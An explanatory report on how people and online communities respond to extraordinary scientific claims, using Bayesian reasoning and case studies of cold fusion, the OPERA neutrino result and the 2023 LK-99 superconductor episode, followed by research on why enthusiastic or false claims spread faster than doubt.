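# Why online communities overreact to extraordinary scientific claims

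## What is an extraordinary scientific claim, and what would count as overreacting to it?

An extraordinary scientific claim is one that would be very important if true and was improbable given what people knew beforehand. For example, in March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced evidence of cold fusion, nuclear reactions like those in the sun but at close to room temperature. In September 2011, physicists on the European OPERA experiment reported measurements of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, travelling faster than light. In July 2023, a South Korean team presented LK-99 as a superconductor (a material that carries electricity without resistance) at room temperature and ordinary pressure.

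In this report, overreacting to an extraordinary claim means giving it a higher probability, or acting on it more strongly, than the evidence available at the time supports. Underreacting means giving it a lower probability than that evidence supports. Neither depends on how intense the discussion was or whether the claim turned out to be true.

The word "extraordinary" comes from a slogan that the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in 1979, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Deming (2016) points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never defined the term, and other writers have meant different things by it. For the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an extraordinary event was a very improbable one, like drawing the single black ball from an urn that holds a million. For David Hume, writing about miracles, a claim was extraordinary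 only if a massive body of existing evidence directly contradicted it. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi used the word to mean "unexpected", which depends on who hears the claim. Deming agrees with Hume, and worries that people use the slogan to dismiss claims that are merely new.

The definition used here is closer to Laplace's, because Hume's would leave out LK-99, the claimed room-temperature superconductor. Faster-than-light neutrinos would contradict the theory of relativity, but a room-temperature superconductor would contradict nothing so basic. *The Superconductor Flap of 2023* (2023), a blog post from the first days of the excitement, therefore concluded "probably not, but it's not impossible." The reason for doubt was that nobody else had yet made the material work, and until somebody did, a mistake was the most likely explanation.

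People often confuse a claim's importance with its improbability, but the two are separate. The online essay *extraordinary claims* gives the example of buying a house in San Francisco. A buyer with millions of dollars at stake will pay a third party to check that the seller owns the house, even though the seller's owning it is not improbable. High stakes justify seeking more certainty, but they don't change how probable a claim is, because the laws of physics don't depend on whether a result would be convenient or disastrous for people. Readers can make this mistake in either direction, by rejecting a claim because it would be so important or by accepting it for the same reason.

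### Attention, belief and action

People can respond to an extraordinary claim with attention, belief or action. Attention means reading about the claim, discussing it and following the news. Belief is the probability a person assigns to the claim. Action means staking something on it, such as by risking money, making a purchase or changing research plans. Someone can follow a claim closely while thinking it is very unlikely to be true.

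Philosophers of science similarly distinguish accepting a theory from pursuing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) starts from Larry Laudan's list of the stances scientists take towards theories, which include accepting, rejecting, pursuing and entertaining them. Scientists pursue an idea by working out its consequences and testing them, which they can do without thinking it true or even probable. Whether the work is worthwhile depends on how the expected gain, the value of success multiplied by its probability, compares with the time and resources required. Suppose a test takes a laboratory one week, and a working room-temperature superconductor would be worth a hundred thousand weeks of work. If the probability of success is 1 in 1,000, the expected gain is worth a hundred weeks of work, so the test is well worth running. But the fiftieth laboratory to try a recipe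 learns much less than the first, so a community can put too much work into a claim even if each laboratory, considering only its own time and resources, made a defensible choice.

The philosopher Huw Price has taken the argument from stakes further than most. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) argues that investigating cold fusion would waste a little time and money if it proved a dead end, while wrongly dismissing a source of clean energy could waste a generation. Price accepts that surprising claims need a great deal of evidence, but denies that this is a reason to ignore the evidence that exists. Sagan thought much the same, and Deming quotes his remark that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued". In deciding whether a claim deserves attention, it seems right to judge by the stakes alone, and the argument works even at very low probabilities.

 

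The argument justifies looking at cold fusion even for someone who thinks it very unlikely to work, but it doesn't justify expecting success. Price went that far in a 2015 essay about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who said he had a working cold fusion reactor. Price was impressed by two favourable test reports from Swedish and Italian physicists, a US patent and a respectable investor. He called the evidence inconclusive but suspected that the field would soon be mainstream. Rossi's backers then declined to pay an $89 million success fee, and a lawsuit followed. By the end of 2017, the material from the case and a demonstration in Stockholm had left Price with little confidence in the device. The stakes were as high as in 2015, but the evidence behind his forecast now looked weaker.

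Long threads and heavy news coverage measure attention rather than belief, so they do not establish overreaction. The OPERA result shows how much the two can differ. In *Question to Laypersons*, the physicist Matt Strassler (2012) asked non-scientists what they had made of the affair. He recalled that news media made a huge deal of the idea that Einstein was wrong, while the vast majority of professional physicists assumed a mistake. One reader who had followed the story avidly replied that their odds at the time were 90% for a simple measurement error, 9% for some other interesting effect and 1% for a real exception to the speed limit.

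On the forum LessWrong, the thread *Particles break light-speed limit?* included a long discussion of time travel and causality. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, offered to bet up to a total of $20,000, at 99 to 1, that nobody would be able to send information faster than light, and added that the true probability of anyone doing so was lower still. Another commenter thought there was about a 10% chance that something like a weak consensus would form behind the faster-than-light result within three years. If anything in the thread was an overreaction, it was probably that 10% estimate, which a critic can dispute only because the commenter wrote down a number.

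Betting on an extraordinary claim doesn't necessarily show that the bettor believes it. One reader was ready to put up $202 against Yudkowsky, who would have owed almost the full $20,000 if he lost. That bet makes sense for anyone who thinks the claim has more than a 1% chance of being true. Another person who bet against Yudkowsky had already bet at 98 to 2 that the neutrino result was wrong, so the two bets together guaranteed a profit of one pound whether or not the result was right. Purchases and diverted work are hard to interpret for the same reason, because a laboratory that tries a recipe may think it has only one chance in a hundred of working.

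### How much belief the evidence supports

A critic who calls a probability too high needs some idea of the right one. The usual starting point is a base rate, the share of past claims of the same kind that turned out to be true. Those past claims are the reference class, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones to include. The base rate supplies a prior, the probability given to a claim before a particular piece of evidence comes in. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

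Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1 in 100 becomes odds of 1 to 99:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose that 1 claim in 100 of some kind is true, and that a new piece of evidence is 10 times as likely to appear when the claim is true. Among 1,000 such claims, 10 are true and 990 are false. If the evidence appears for, say, half of the true claims and a twentieth of the false ones, it appears for 5 true claims and about 50 false ones. A claim with this evidence therefore has about a 9% chance of being true.

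The evidence in this example is good enough to multiply the odds by ten, but the claim is still probably false. Reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 99. The effect is stronger when the prior is smaller. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a condition that affects 1 person in 15,000 and a physical sign that is ten times as common among those who have it. The odds that a person with the sign has the condition are only about 1 to 1,500. In the first example, someone who answers 50% has overreacted, while someone who answers 1% because such claims are true 1% of the time has underreacted by ignoring the new evidence.

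In practice the likelihood ratio is hard to judge, and impressive statistics can mislead. OPERA had more than 16,000 events and a significance of "six sigma", which means that random scatter alone would almost never produce so large an effect. But that figure did not account for equipment faults, one of which turned out to be a badly connected optical cable. If one in fifty measurements this difficult hides an error big enough to imitate the effect, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 50, however many events the team records. The possibility of lying also lowers the likelihood ratio because, as *extraordinary claims* explains, a motive to deceive weakens the evidence a person offers without changing the prior.

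OPERA and the LK-99 team both published their results as preprints, papers made public before other scientists have reviewed them for a journal. Replication, an independent attempt to obtain the same result, usually settles such claims. The attempt needs to be independent because repeating an experiment can repeat its errors. OPERA ran its own experiment again in late 2011 with shorter bursts of neutrinos and got the same answer, since the faulty equipment was still in place. ICARUS, a rival experiment in the same underground laboratory, then timed neutrinos from the same beam with its own detector and found that they arrived at the expected time.

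### Which way people err

Economists use nearly the same definitions. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) gives the example of an investor who thinks an asset is equally likely to be good or bad. Good assets rise in price 70% of the time and bad ones 30%. After seeing the price rise, the investor should raise the probability that the asset is good from 50% to 70%. Raising it less is underreaction, and raising it more is overreaction. These definitions cover only the size of the change. A probability can also end up too high because it started too high, as when a reader who has never heard of the earlier failures begins at even odds and then weighs the new evidence perfectly. Partial information can have a similar effect. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) gives a formal account of how people who reason correctly from the evidence they have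 seen can still overreact relative to all the evidence.

People overreact to some kinds of evidence and underreact to others. In experiments where volunteers guessed which bag a coloured ball came from, Ba and colleagues found that people mostly underreacted when there were two bags. With three bags most overreacted, and the effect grew as the number of bags rose to eleven. Surprising evidence also produced overreaction. The strength of the evidence matters too. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. Participants treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were, and made too little of strong ones. A blurry video of a new material is plausibly a weak signal in a complicated setting, but guessing which bag a ball came from is very different from judging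 a claim in physics, so the analogy is weak.

Overreaction and underreaction can do different amounts of harm. Suppose a reader should buy shares in a new technology only if its chance of working is above 60%, and wouldn't buy them without any news. Then news arrives that supports a probability of 55%. A reader who overreacts and settles on 75% buys the shares, and would have been better off without the news. A reader who underreacts ends up between the old probability and the right one, and the worst result is a missed opportunity. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) uses this contrast to argue that underreaction is less harmful. But the comparison is with having no information, and Price's point about clean energy still applies because a missed opportunity can be enormous.

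### What a later failure proves

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, so when a claim collapses, they may conclude that everyone who took it seriously was foolish. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions and gave them all the relevant odds. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Participants who were asked said outcomes should not count. Hindsight adds to the problem because people who know how something ended overestimate how predictable it was.

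So a claim's failure does not show that a person was wrong to give it a 10% chance, and its success would not have justified giving it 95% on the basis of a blurry video. The same applies to disbelief. If a claim that deserved 2% turns out to be true, the people who said 2% made no error, but anyone who refused to look at good evidence for it did. Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes are still informative in two ways. They can hint at what a person knew that others did not, and over a series of similar cases they show how often such things happen, which is how people estimate base rates.

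A series also makes it possible to test for overreaction without knowing the right probability for any single claim. The probabilities can come from a prediction market, where people bet on an event and the price can be read as its probability. Augenblick and colleagues compare how much such prices move with how much uncertainty they remove. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is the probability times one minus the probability, so a claim at 5% starts with 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. For someone who updates correctly, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. If a price goes from 5% to 50%, falls back to 5% and ends at zero when the claim fails, its movement is about 0.41, more than eight times the initial uncertainty.

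One such spike is weak evidence of overreaction, because even when traders are rational, a price that starts at 5% can reach 50% as often as one time in ten. If such spikes happened much more often, or if far fewer than half of the claims that reached 50% turned out to be true, the traders would be overreacting. Even then, the price would be an imperfect measure of belief, because it also depends on how the traders feel about risk.

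## What happened online when LK-99 was announced?

In an ordinary wire, electrons lose energy by bouncing off atoms, but in a superconductor they form pairs that move through the material without resistance. Scientific American's *Viral New Superconductivity Claims Leave Many Scientists Skeptical*, an explainer from the first days of the LK-99 story, notes that aluminium must be cooled to about one degree above absolute zero to superconduct. In 1987 researchers discovered materials that superconduct at 77 kelvin (−196 °C), which cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. More recently they found some that work at much higher temperatures, but only under more than a million atmospheres of pressure. A material that superconducted without extreme cold or pressure could make power grids more efficient and MRI scanners smaller and cheaper.

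Superconductors also push magnetic fields out of their interior. This is called the Meissner effect, and it lets them float above a magnet. Floating doesn't prove superconductivity, though, because magnets also repel many ordinary materials. These diamagnetic materials, which include graphite, frogs and strawberries, float if the magnet is strong enough. Magnets attract ferromagnetic materials such as iron, but a sliver of iron can still stand on end on top of a magnet. A convincing case for a new superconductor therefore needs careful measurements of both resistance and magnetism.

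### From the preprints to the first failures

On 22 July 2023 the team behind LK-99 posted two papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics. They had already described the material that April in a Korean crystal-growth journal, but few people had noticed. The name combines the initials of Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim with 1999, the year they say they first made the material. One preprint had three authors and the other had six, and online commenters pointed out that a Nobel Prize can go to at most three people.

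*Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature and atmospheric pressure and mechanism* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the six-author preprint, gave a recipe for LK-99. The chemist bakes lead oxide with lead sulfate, and copper with phosphorus, then grinds the two products together and heats the powder in a sealed tube at 925 °C. The team reported a sharp drop in resistivity (a material's resistance, adjusted for the size of the sample) at 104.8 °C, a very strong diamagnetic response, and a sample that levitated at room temperature, "although the levitation is not perfect".

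On 25 July one of the six, Hyun-Tak Kim, posted a video of the levitation. New York's *The Floating Speck That Promised to Change the World* describes a chip of dark material about as wide as the tip of a ballpoint pen. One end rests on a metal surface, and the other hovers and bobs when pushed. Alex Kaplan, who had studied physics at Princeton, came across LK-99 on the news site Hacker News and wrote on Twitter that "today might have seen the biggest physics discovery of my lifetime". The post has had 30 million views, and DT Next counted more than 132,000 likes. Kaplan's thread also listed possible applications, and Know Your Meme's *Why Are There Memes About Superconductors?* credits it with starting both the discussion and the jokes. Within hours the traffic had crashed the website of the Quantum Energy Research Centre, the Seoul company where Lee and Kim worked.

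The recipe needed no high-pressure equipment, so people outside the field could try it too. *Inside the DIY Race to Replicate LK-99*, from TGN's Newsletter, follows Andrew McCalip, who set out to make the material in his startup's lab. He had three of the four ingredients but lacked red phosphorus, which the US government controls because people use it to make methamphetamine. His followers suggested melting down match heads or looking on the craft marketplace Etsy. In Prague, Ross Colman and colleagues at Charles University took part in a replication attempt that the public could watch live.

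More levitation videos followed. Most showed a fragment standing on one corner, as in the original. Others showed fragments floating completely free of the magnet, and those turned out to be fakes, according to the blog post *LK-99* (2023). The blogger also faked a video of a lump of "LK-99" hovering over a hard drive magnet, to show how easy it was. Numerous people thought it was real, even though the accompanying tweet said it was fake. This anecdote doesn't show how many viewers were fooled, but it is more direct evidence of misplaced belief than view counts are.

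The first failed replications came by 31 July, nine days after the preprints. V. P. S. Awana's group at India's National Physical Laboratory made the material and reported in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023) that it did not levitate or show bulk diamagnetism. In *Semiconducting transport in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O sintered from Pb2SO5 and Cu3P* (2023), Liu, Meng and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing described a pellet whose X-ray pattern closely matched the Korean one. Its resistivity at room temperature was at least ten million times that of a typical metal, and they felt no repulsion when they set it on a magnet.

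Two failed replications could not settle whether LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, because the recipe left a lot out. Colman told Harris (2023), in *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests*, that it omitted the dimensions of the equipment, how the temperature should change between stages, and the material's melting point of 925 °C. Fans of LK-99 argued that the laboratories had made it wrong. That was reasonable to suspect at the time, and the failures deserved less weight than they would have had with a precise recipe.

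### What specialists said in the first week

Specialists were doubtful before anyone had tried to replicate the result. Richard Greene, who has worked on superconductors since the 1970s, said on 27 July that the video looked impressive, but that the sample might be floating "just because it's a diamagnetic material" (Harris, 2023, *Have scientists in Korea discovered the first room-temperature, ambient-pressure superconductor?*). James Hamlin of the University of Florida thought one of the magnetic measurements looked odd. Douglas Natelson of Rice University noticed that both preprints plotted what appeared to be the same magnetic data, but with a vertical scale about 7,000 times larger in one. The mismatch didn't disprove the result, but Natelson called it "pretty sloppy" and said it did not encourage confidence. Nigel Hussey of the University of Bristol wanted to wait for another group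 to reproduce the result.

None of them said that LK-99 was impossible, but they asked what else could have produced the same observations, and they could already name one possible explanation for the levitation. Much of the popular discussion was about what would follow if the claim were true. *The Superconductor Flap of 2023* said that this was "still a big if", but that a true result would be the biggest science news of the century so far, bigger even than the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The Conversation, another popular outlet, warned readers that no earlier claim of room-temperature superconductivity had withstood scrutiny. So anyone who wanted a sceptical account could easily find one.

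Kaplan's "might" could mean quite a low probability. Danielle Fong went further on 30 July, in a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *My current LK99 questions*. A graph in the three-author preprint showed the voltage across the sample staying near zero until the current reached a certain level, then jumping. This happens in a superconductor when the current becomes too large for it to stay superconducting. Fong thought nobody could get such a graph by accident: "you either faked it, or really found something".

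A third possibility was an honest measurement of something other than superconductivity. The most thorough replication, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, was published in November 2023 by Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues at the University of Houston. They obtained the same kind of jump while measuring the sample's temperature, and found that the current was heating the sample. At around 55 °C on their thermometer, which lagged behind the sample itself, an impurity changed its crystal structure and the resistance rose sharply. Fong's argument left no probability for this explanation, and so made the evidence look far stronger than it was. Few people in July could have named the impurity, but it was already clear that the samples were impure and that strange readings are common in this field. Natelson told Scientific American that week that people often see "weird stuff" that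 doesn't pan out.

### Griffin's calculation

At the end of July, the LK-99 claim got what looked like theoretical support. In *Origin of correlated isolated flat bands in copper-substituted lead phosphate apatite*, Sinéad Griffin (2023) of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated how electrons would behave in lead apatite, the mineral LK-99 is based on, when copper atoms replace some of the lead. She used density functional theory, a standard method for working out a crystal's electronic structure.

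Electrons in a crystal can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. In most bands, an electron's energy depends strongly on its momentum. In a flat band, it barely changes with momentum, so many electrons have almost the same energy, and the forces between them matter more than their motion. Griffin found two flat bands at the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the available states at absolute zero. Only electrons near that level take part in conduction. Several known families of high-temperature superconductors have a similar feature.

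Flat bands attract attention because of a formula for the critical temperature T, below which a material superconducts:

T ∝ exp(−1 / (U × ρ))

Here U is the strength of the attraction between electrons, and ρ is the number of electron states at the Fermi level. When ρ is small, the exponential makes T tiny. In a flat band, ρ becomes very large and T grows in proportion to U. But the formula assumes that the electrons attract one another, and Griffin's calculation did not show that they do. She wrote that the result would suggest superconductivity at higher temperatures "if previous assumptions about band flatness driving superconductivity are correct".

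Another caveat was where the copper sits. Lead apatite has two kinds of lead site, called Pb(1) and Pb(2). Griffin found the flat bands with copper on Pb(1), but none at the Fermi level with copper on Pb(2). Copper on Pb(2) also had the lower energy by 1.08 electronvolts, about ten times the typical thermal energy in a furnace at 925 °C, so copper would be much more likely to occupy that site. Griffin noted this in the paper and warned that it could make a superconducting sample hard to produce.

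Griffin announced the paper on Twitter with a clip of Barack Obama dropping a microphone. Harris records that LK-99's fans were elated, and replies included "This is so badass" and "Incredibly based tweet". Griffin had tested no material. She had taken the position of the copper from the Korean preprint and worked out what would follow if it was right. But the announcement must have looked like confirmation from a US national laboratory to anyone who saw only the clip and the words "flat bands".

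Finding flat bands could only modestly raise the odds that LK-99 was a superconductor, because they also occur in materials that don't superconduct. A team in Shenyang independently reached a similar result, but both calculations started from the same reported structure, so their agreement was little evidence that the structure was correct. The caveat about copper gave believers a good reason to discount failed replications, since most attempts would put the copper in the wrong place. But it also made the original report harder to believe, because the Korean team would have needed luck to get the copper in the right place, and they had reported their drop in resistance in a pellet a centimetre long.

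Later calculations were less encouraging. Swift (2023), in *Comment on "Origin of correlated isolated flat bands"*, used a more advanced method and got a qualitatively different electronic structure, but it did not rule out superconductivity. Theorists working with Andrei Bernevig and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University concluded that flat bands of this type tend to produce magnetism rather than superconductivity. They also calculated that copper was unlikely to enter the crystal in the amounts the Korean team had assumed.

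### Why the sample stood up on the magnet

By mid-August experimenters had explanations for both of the most striking observations, beginning with the levitation. Shuang Jia's group at Peking University made its own LK-99 and found that one or two thin flakes stood up over a magnet, much like the chip in the video. *Ferromagnetic half levitation of LK-99-like synthetic samples* (Guo, Li and Jia, 2023) reports how one of the flakes responded to magnetic fields of different strengths. The flake was slightly diamagnetic in a very weak field, as the Korean team had reported, but a ferromagnetic response dominated in fields as strong as those near the magnet.

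A thin ferromagnetic flake tends to line up its long side with the magnetic field, as a compass needle does. Above the centre of a magnet the field points upward, so one end of the flake rises while the other stays down. The magnet twists the flake without lifting it. If this explanation is right, the magnet should attract the flake, whereas it would repel a superconductor. To test this, the group put the flake on waxed paper and moved the magnet underneath, and the flake followed it while still standing.

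*Ferromagnetic and insulating behavior in both half magnetic levitation and non-levitation LK-99* (2023) also attributed the effect to ferromagnetism. *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023) found that pieces of either ferromagnetic or diamagnetic material can stand up in this way, so viewers could not tell from a video alone which kind of material it showed. None of these groups had the chip from the Korean video, and Guo and colleagues could not identify the ferromagnetic ingredient in their own flakes. The groups showed that the effect did not require superconductivity, which took away most of the video's value as evidence, but they did not show what had happened in Seoul.

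### Why the resistance dropped

The drop in resistance was harder to explain, and the explanation came from the recipe. Lee and colleagues wrote that the sulfur in the lead sulfate evaporated during heating, but some of it combined with copper to form copper sulfide (Cu2S), which showed up in X-ray measurements of their samples. The recipe is also badly unbalanced, yielding 17 parts of copper for every part of copper-doped crystal, according to Nature's *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn’t a superconductor* (2023).

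Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the precise temperature the Korean team had reported. "I was like, wait a minute, I know this temperature," he told Nature. Copper sulfide changes from one crystal structure to another at about 104 °C. The University of Illinois (2023) credits Jain with identifying "an important confounding effect" in the LK-99 reports.

Jianlin Luo's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing tested the idea directly and reported the results in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They bought pure copper sulfide, pressed it into a pellet and cooled it. Its resistivity fell from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimetres between 385.6 and 381.5 kelvin (about 112 and 108 °C), a factor of more than 2,000. They then made two batches of LK-99, one with roughly 5% copper sulfide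 and the other with roughly 70%, and saw a sudden change near 370 kelvin in both. The resistivity never reached zero.

They also suggested that the Korean team could measure the resistance during both warming and cooling, which would help to tell this kind of abrupt change in crystal structure from a superconducting transition. The structural change happens at a higher temperature during warming than during cooling, and in pure copper sulfide the gap was about 13 degrees. A superconducting transition is of a different kind and shouldn't show such a gap.

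If copper sulfide was responsible, LK-99 without it should have shown nothing unusual. Puphal, Akbar and colleagues (2023) at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew pure crystals from sulfur-free ingredients, as described in *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*. TechSpot's *Worldwide scientific collaboration finds LK-99 is not a room-temperature superconductor* dates the result to 14 August. The crystals were purplish and transparent, had a resistance of millions of ohms, and showed no superconducting transition between 2 and 800 kelvin. Griffin's caveat had raised hopes for crystals with copper in the favourable lead site. As far as the group could tell from X-ray data, copper occupied about a tenth of each kind of lead site, including the favourable one, and the crystals were still insulators.

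Awana's group tried again with purer ingredients and also found no superconductivity, as it reported in *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023). *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023), by Timokhin, Chen and colleagues at the University of Manchester, reported no sign of superconductivity either. On 15 August the physicist Michael Fuhrer, of Monash University in Australia, called the copper sulfide result "the final nail in the coffin".

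In a Houston study that autumn, Habamahoro and colleagues tested two samples that contained copper sulfide as an impurity, a third made by a route that avoided it, and pure copper sulfide. The drop in resistance, the magnetic shift near 400 kelvin and the voltage jumps all appeared in a sample with the impurity and in pure copper sulfide, but not in the sample without it. They did not reproduce the levitation. They also pointed out that one of the published values for the very strong diamagnetism was larger than even a perfect superconductor could produce, which suggests an error in the numbers.

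Fuhrer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever prove that the original samples contained no superconductor. In August, Colman still saw "a spark of hope" that some rare impurity in them might be superconducting, though no other laboratory could reproduce an effect that came from a single grain. Fuhrer considered the team competent scientists who had been "fooled in a rather subtle and surprising way".

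### Why this claim and not Dias's?

A few months before LK-99, the physicist Ranga Dias published a claim of superconductivity at 294 kelvin (21 °C) in a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen. Retractions have since discredited much of Dias's work, but even when the paper was new, it drew far less public attention than LK-99 did. The pseudonymous blogger bhauth (2024) tried to explain the difference a year later in *LK-99 in retrospect*. When LK-99 was announced, bhauth was sceptical and reminded readers that iron filings can stand up on a magnet.

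Two of bhauth's reasons concern the claims themselves. Dias's compound needed about 10,000 atmospheres of pressure and LK-99 needed none, so far more people could try to make LK-99, or pretend to have made it. LK-99 also came with an appealing video. The point about pressure is well supported. Habamahoro and colleagues also say that so many groups attempted replications so quickly because the experiments required no pressure, and McCalip could hardly have joined in if they had required it. The video was at the centre of the early coverage, but nobody knows how far the claim would have spread without it.

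The other explanations are conjecture. According to bhauth, people become more sceptical of all science news after a big story collapses and then gradually relax, and by July 2023 it had been a while since the last collapse. The timing fits poorly, because a journal had retracted one of Dias's superconductivity papers only the week before, amid suspicions of fabricated data, according to The Conversation's article on LK-99. Few people outside physics may have heard about the retraction, but then the theory depends on what the public had noticed, which bhauth doesn't measure. Two further suggestions are that short misleading videos had not previously combined with social media to spread bad science, and that technological optimists were looking for arguments to use against pessimists. Know Your Meme adds that the film *Oppenheimer* came out that same week, which put physics on people's minds.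 All of these are plausible, but a single comparison between two claims that differed in so many ways can't show which ones mattered.

bhauth also describes how the story fed itself. Several Twitter accounts faked replication videos because it was "good social media strategy", and some theorists produced justifications because doing so was probably good for their careers. Fake videos did circulate, as the hard-drive example shows. The remark about theorists is a guess about motives, and at least in Griffin's case the published paper contained the strongest argument against reading too much into it.

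### LK-99 research in 2026

Physicists still study copper-doped lead apatites, though much of the recent work is about magnetism. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) and *Competing Magnetic Ground States in Copper-Doped Pb10P6O25* (2026) appeared in March. *Climbing the ladder* (2025) proposed a way to identify promising materials in the family.

The claim that LK-99 is a superconductor is now a cautionary example. *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, November 2026) treats it as refuted and accepts the copper sulfide explanation. The review also addresses an unresolved result from the replication effort. One group had measured zero resistance in its LK-99 well below room temperature, but found no Meissner effect and ruled out superconductivity. Copper sulfide can't explain that measurement because its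 resistance never falls to zero.

Yuan and colleagues think the error comes from how laboratories measure small resistances. They usually attach four contacts to a sample, two to feed in a current and two to measure the voltage. If the sample is a mixture of metallic and insulating grains, cooling can turn the insulating parts into barriers that cut the voltage contacts off from the current. The current still flows through the metallic part, but the voltmeter reads zero, so the result looks just like superconductivity. The group had seen this in a different mixed material, where one sample showed a sharp but false transition at 72 kelvin.

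About 3% of the samples they made showed a false zero. Nobody has measured the rate for LK-99, and it may well be different. But at 3%, a hundred samples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

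## Why does enthusiasm spread faster than doubt?

Sceptical accounts of LK-99 were easy to find within days, but Alex Kaplan's excited post drew 30 million views. Researchers have attributed this kind of imbalance to what people like to share, what they infer from each other's choices, and which results reach the public. Much of the evidence comes from political rumours, newspaper articles, songs and guessing games, so applying it to scientific claims takes some guesswork. Most of the online studies measure sharing, which is only an indirect sign of belief.

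### Novelty and emotion

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that false news spreads faster than true news. The researchers collected rumours that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. Their data covered about 126,000 original tweets and all the retweets that descended from them. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for the original poster's follower count, activity and account age. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1% of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

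Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that false stories spread faster than true ones because they were more novel. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, and automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, so neither factor explains the difference. To test for novelty, they compared the topics of rumours that about 5,000 users retweeted with the topics of tweets those users could have seen in the previous 60 days. The false rumours differed more from what users had been seeing, and replies to them contained more words expressing surprise and disgust. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, also found that the emotional wording of these rumours helped to explain how they spread. But neither team tested the effect of changing a post's novelty or wording, and Vosoughi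 and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets".

False stories spread further than true ones in all seven main topics in the data, including science, though the gap was widest in politics. This is some direct evidence about scientific claims. However, fact-checkers could reach a verdict on the rumours in the sample, whereas nobody could have settled in the first week whether LK-99 was a superconductor. The study also compares false stories with true stories about other things, rather than enthusiastic posts with doubtful posts about the same claim, which would be more useful here.

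Later work narrowed the finding. False stories had travelled through longer chains of people and spread more broadly at each step. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) pointed out that big retweet trees tend to be both deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they are about. When they compared only trees of the same size, true and false news no longer differed in shape. According to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could have told them apart by the pattern of retweets.

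The remaining explanation is that people who see a false story are more likely to pass it on, which alone can make a large difference. If each share of a true story leads to an average of 0.5 further shares, the story gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 shares in total. If each share of a false story leads to 0.85 further shares, which is 70% more, that story gets about 6.7 in total. So a modest preference for exciting news among individual readers could produce a very lopsided feed, without anyone being especially gullible.

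The shapes of the trees are also uncertain because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to guess who saw the post from whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of the trees under different assumptions. For trees of about 100 people or more, the rebuilt versions shared less than a fifth of their links with the ones Vosoughi and colleagues had used. Measures of depth and breadth changed too. The total number of people in a tree doesn't depend on these guesses, so the results about reach are more trustworthy than those about long chains. The same problem makes it hard to say how much Kaplan himself helped spread the LK-99 claim, because the platform's counts leave out the people who passed the post along.

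For *What Makes Online Content Viral* (2011), Berger and Milkman tracked 6,956 articles on the *New York Times* home page over three months in 2008 and recorded which ones made the newspaper's most-emailed list. Raters scored a random sample of the articles for several emotions, including awe, the feeling of admiration for something greater than oneself. A new scientific discovery was one of the examples of awe. An article one standard deviation above average for awe was about 30% more likely to make the list, even allowing for how prominently the newspaper had displayed it. Surprise raised the chance by 14% and anger by 34%, while sadness lowered it.

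One of the articles that scored high for awe, "Rare Treatment Is Reported to Cure AIDS Patient", made an extraordinary claim that turned out to be true. So awe seems to help dramatic claims spread, including true ones. An explanation of why a magnet can make a flake of rock stand on end probably inspires less awe, although Berger and Milkman did not compare claims with their rebuttals. Doubt need not always be at a disadvantage, because an angry accusation of fraud should spread well too. The evidence on awe is also only a correlation, because the follow-up experiments varied amusement, anger and sadness instead.

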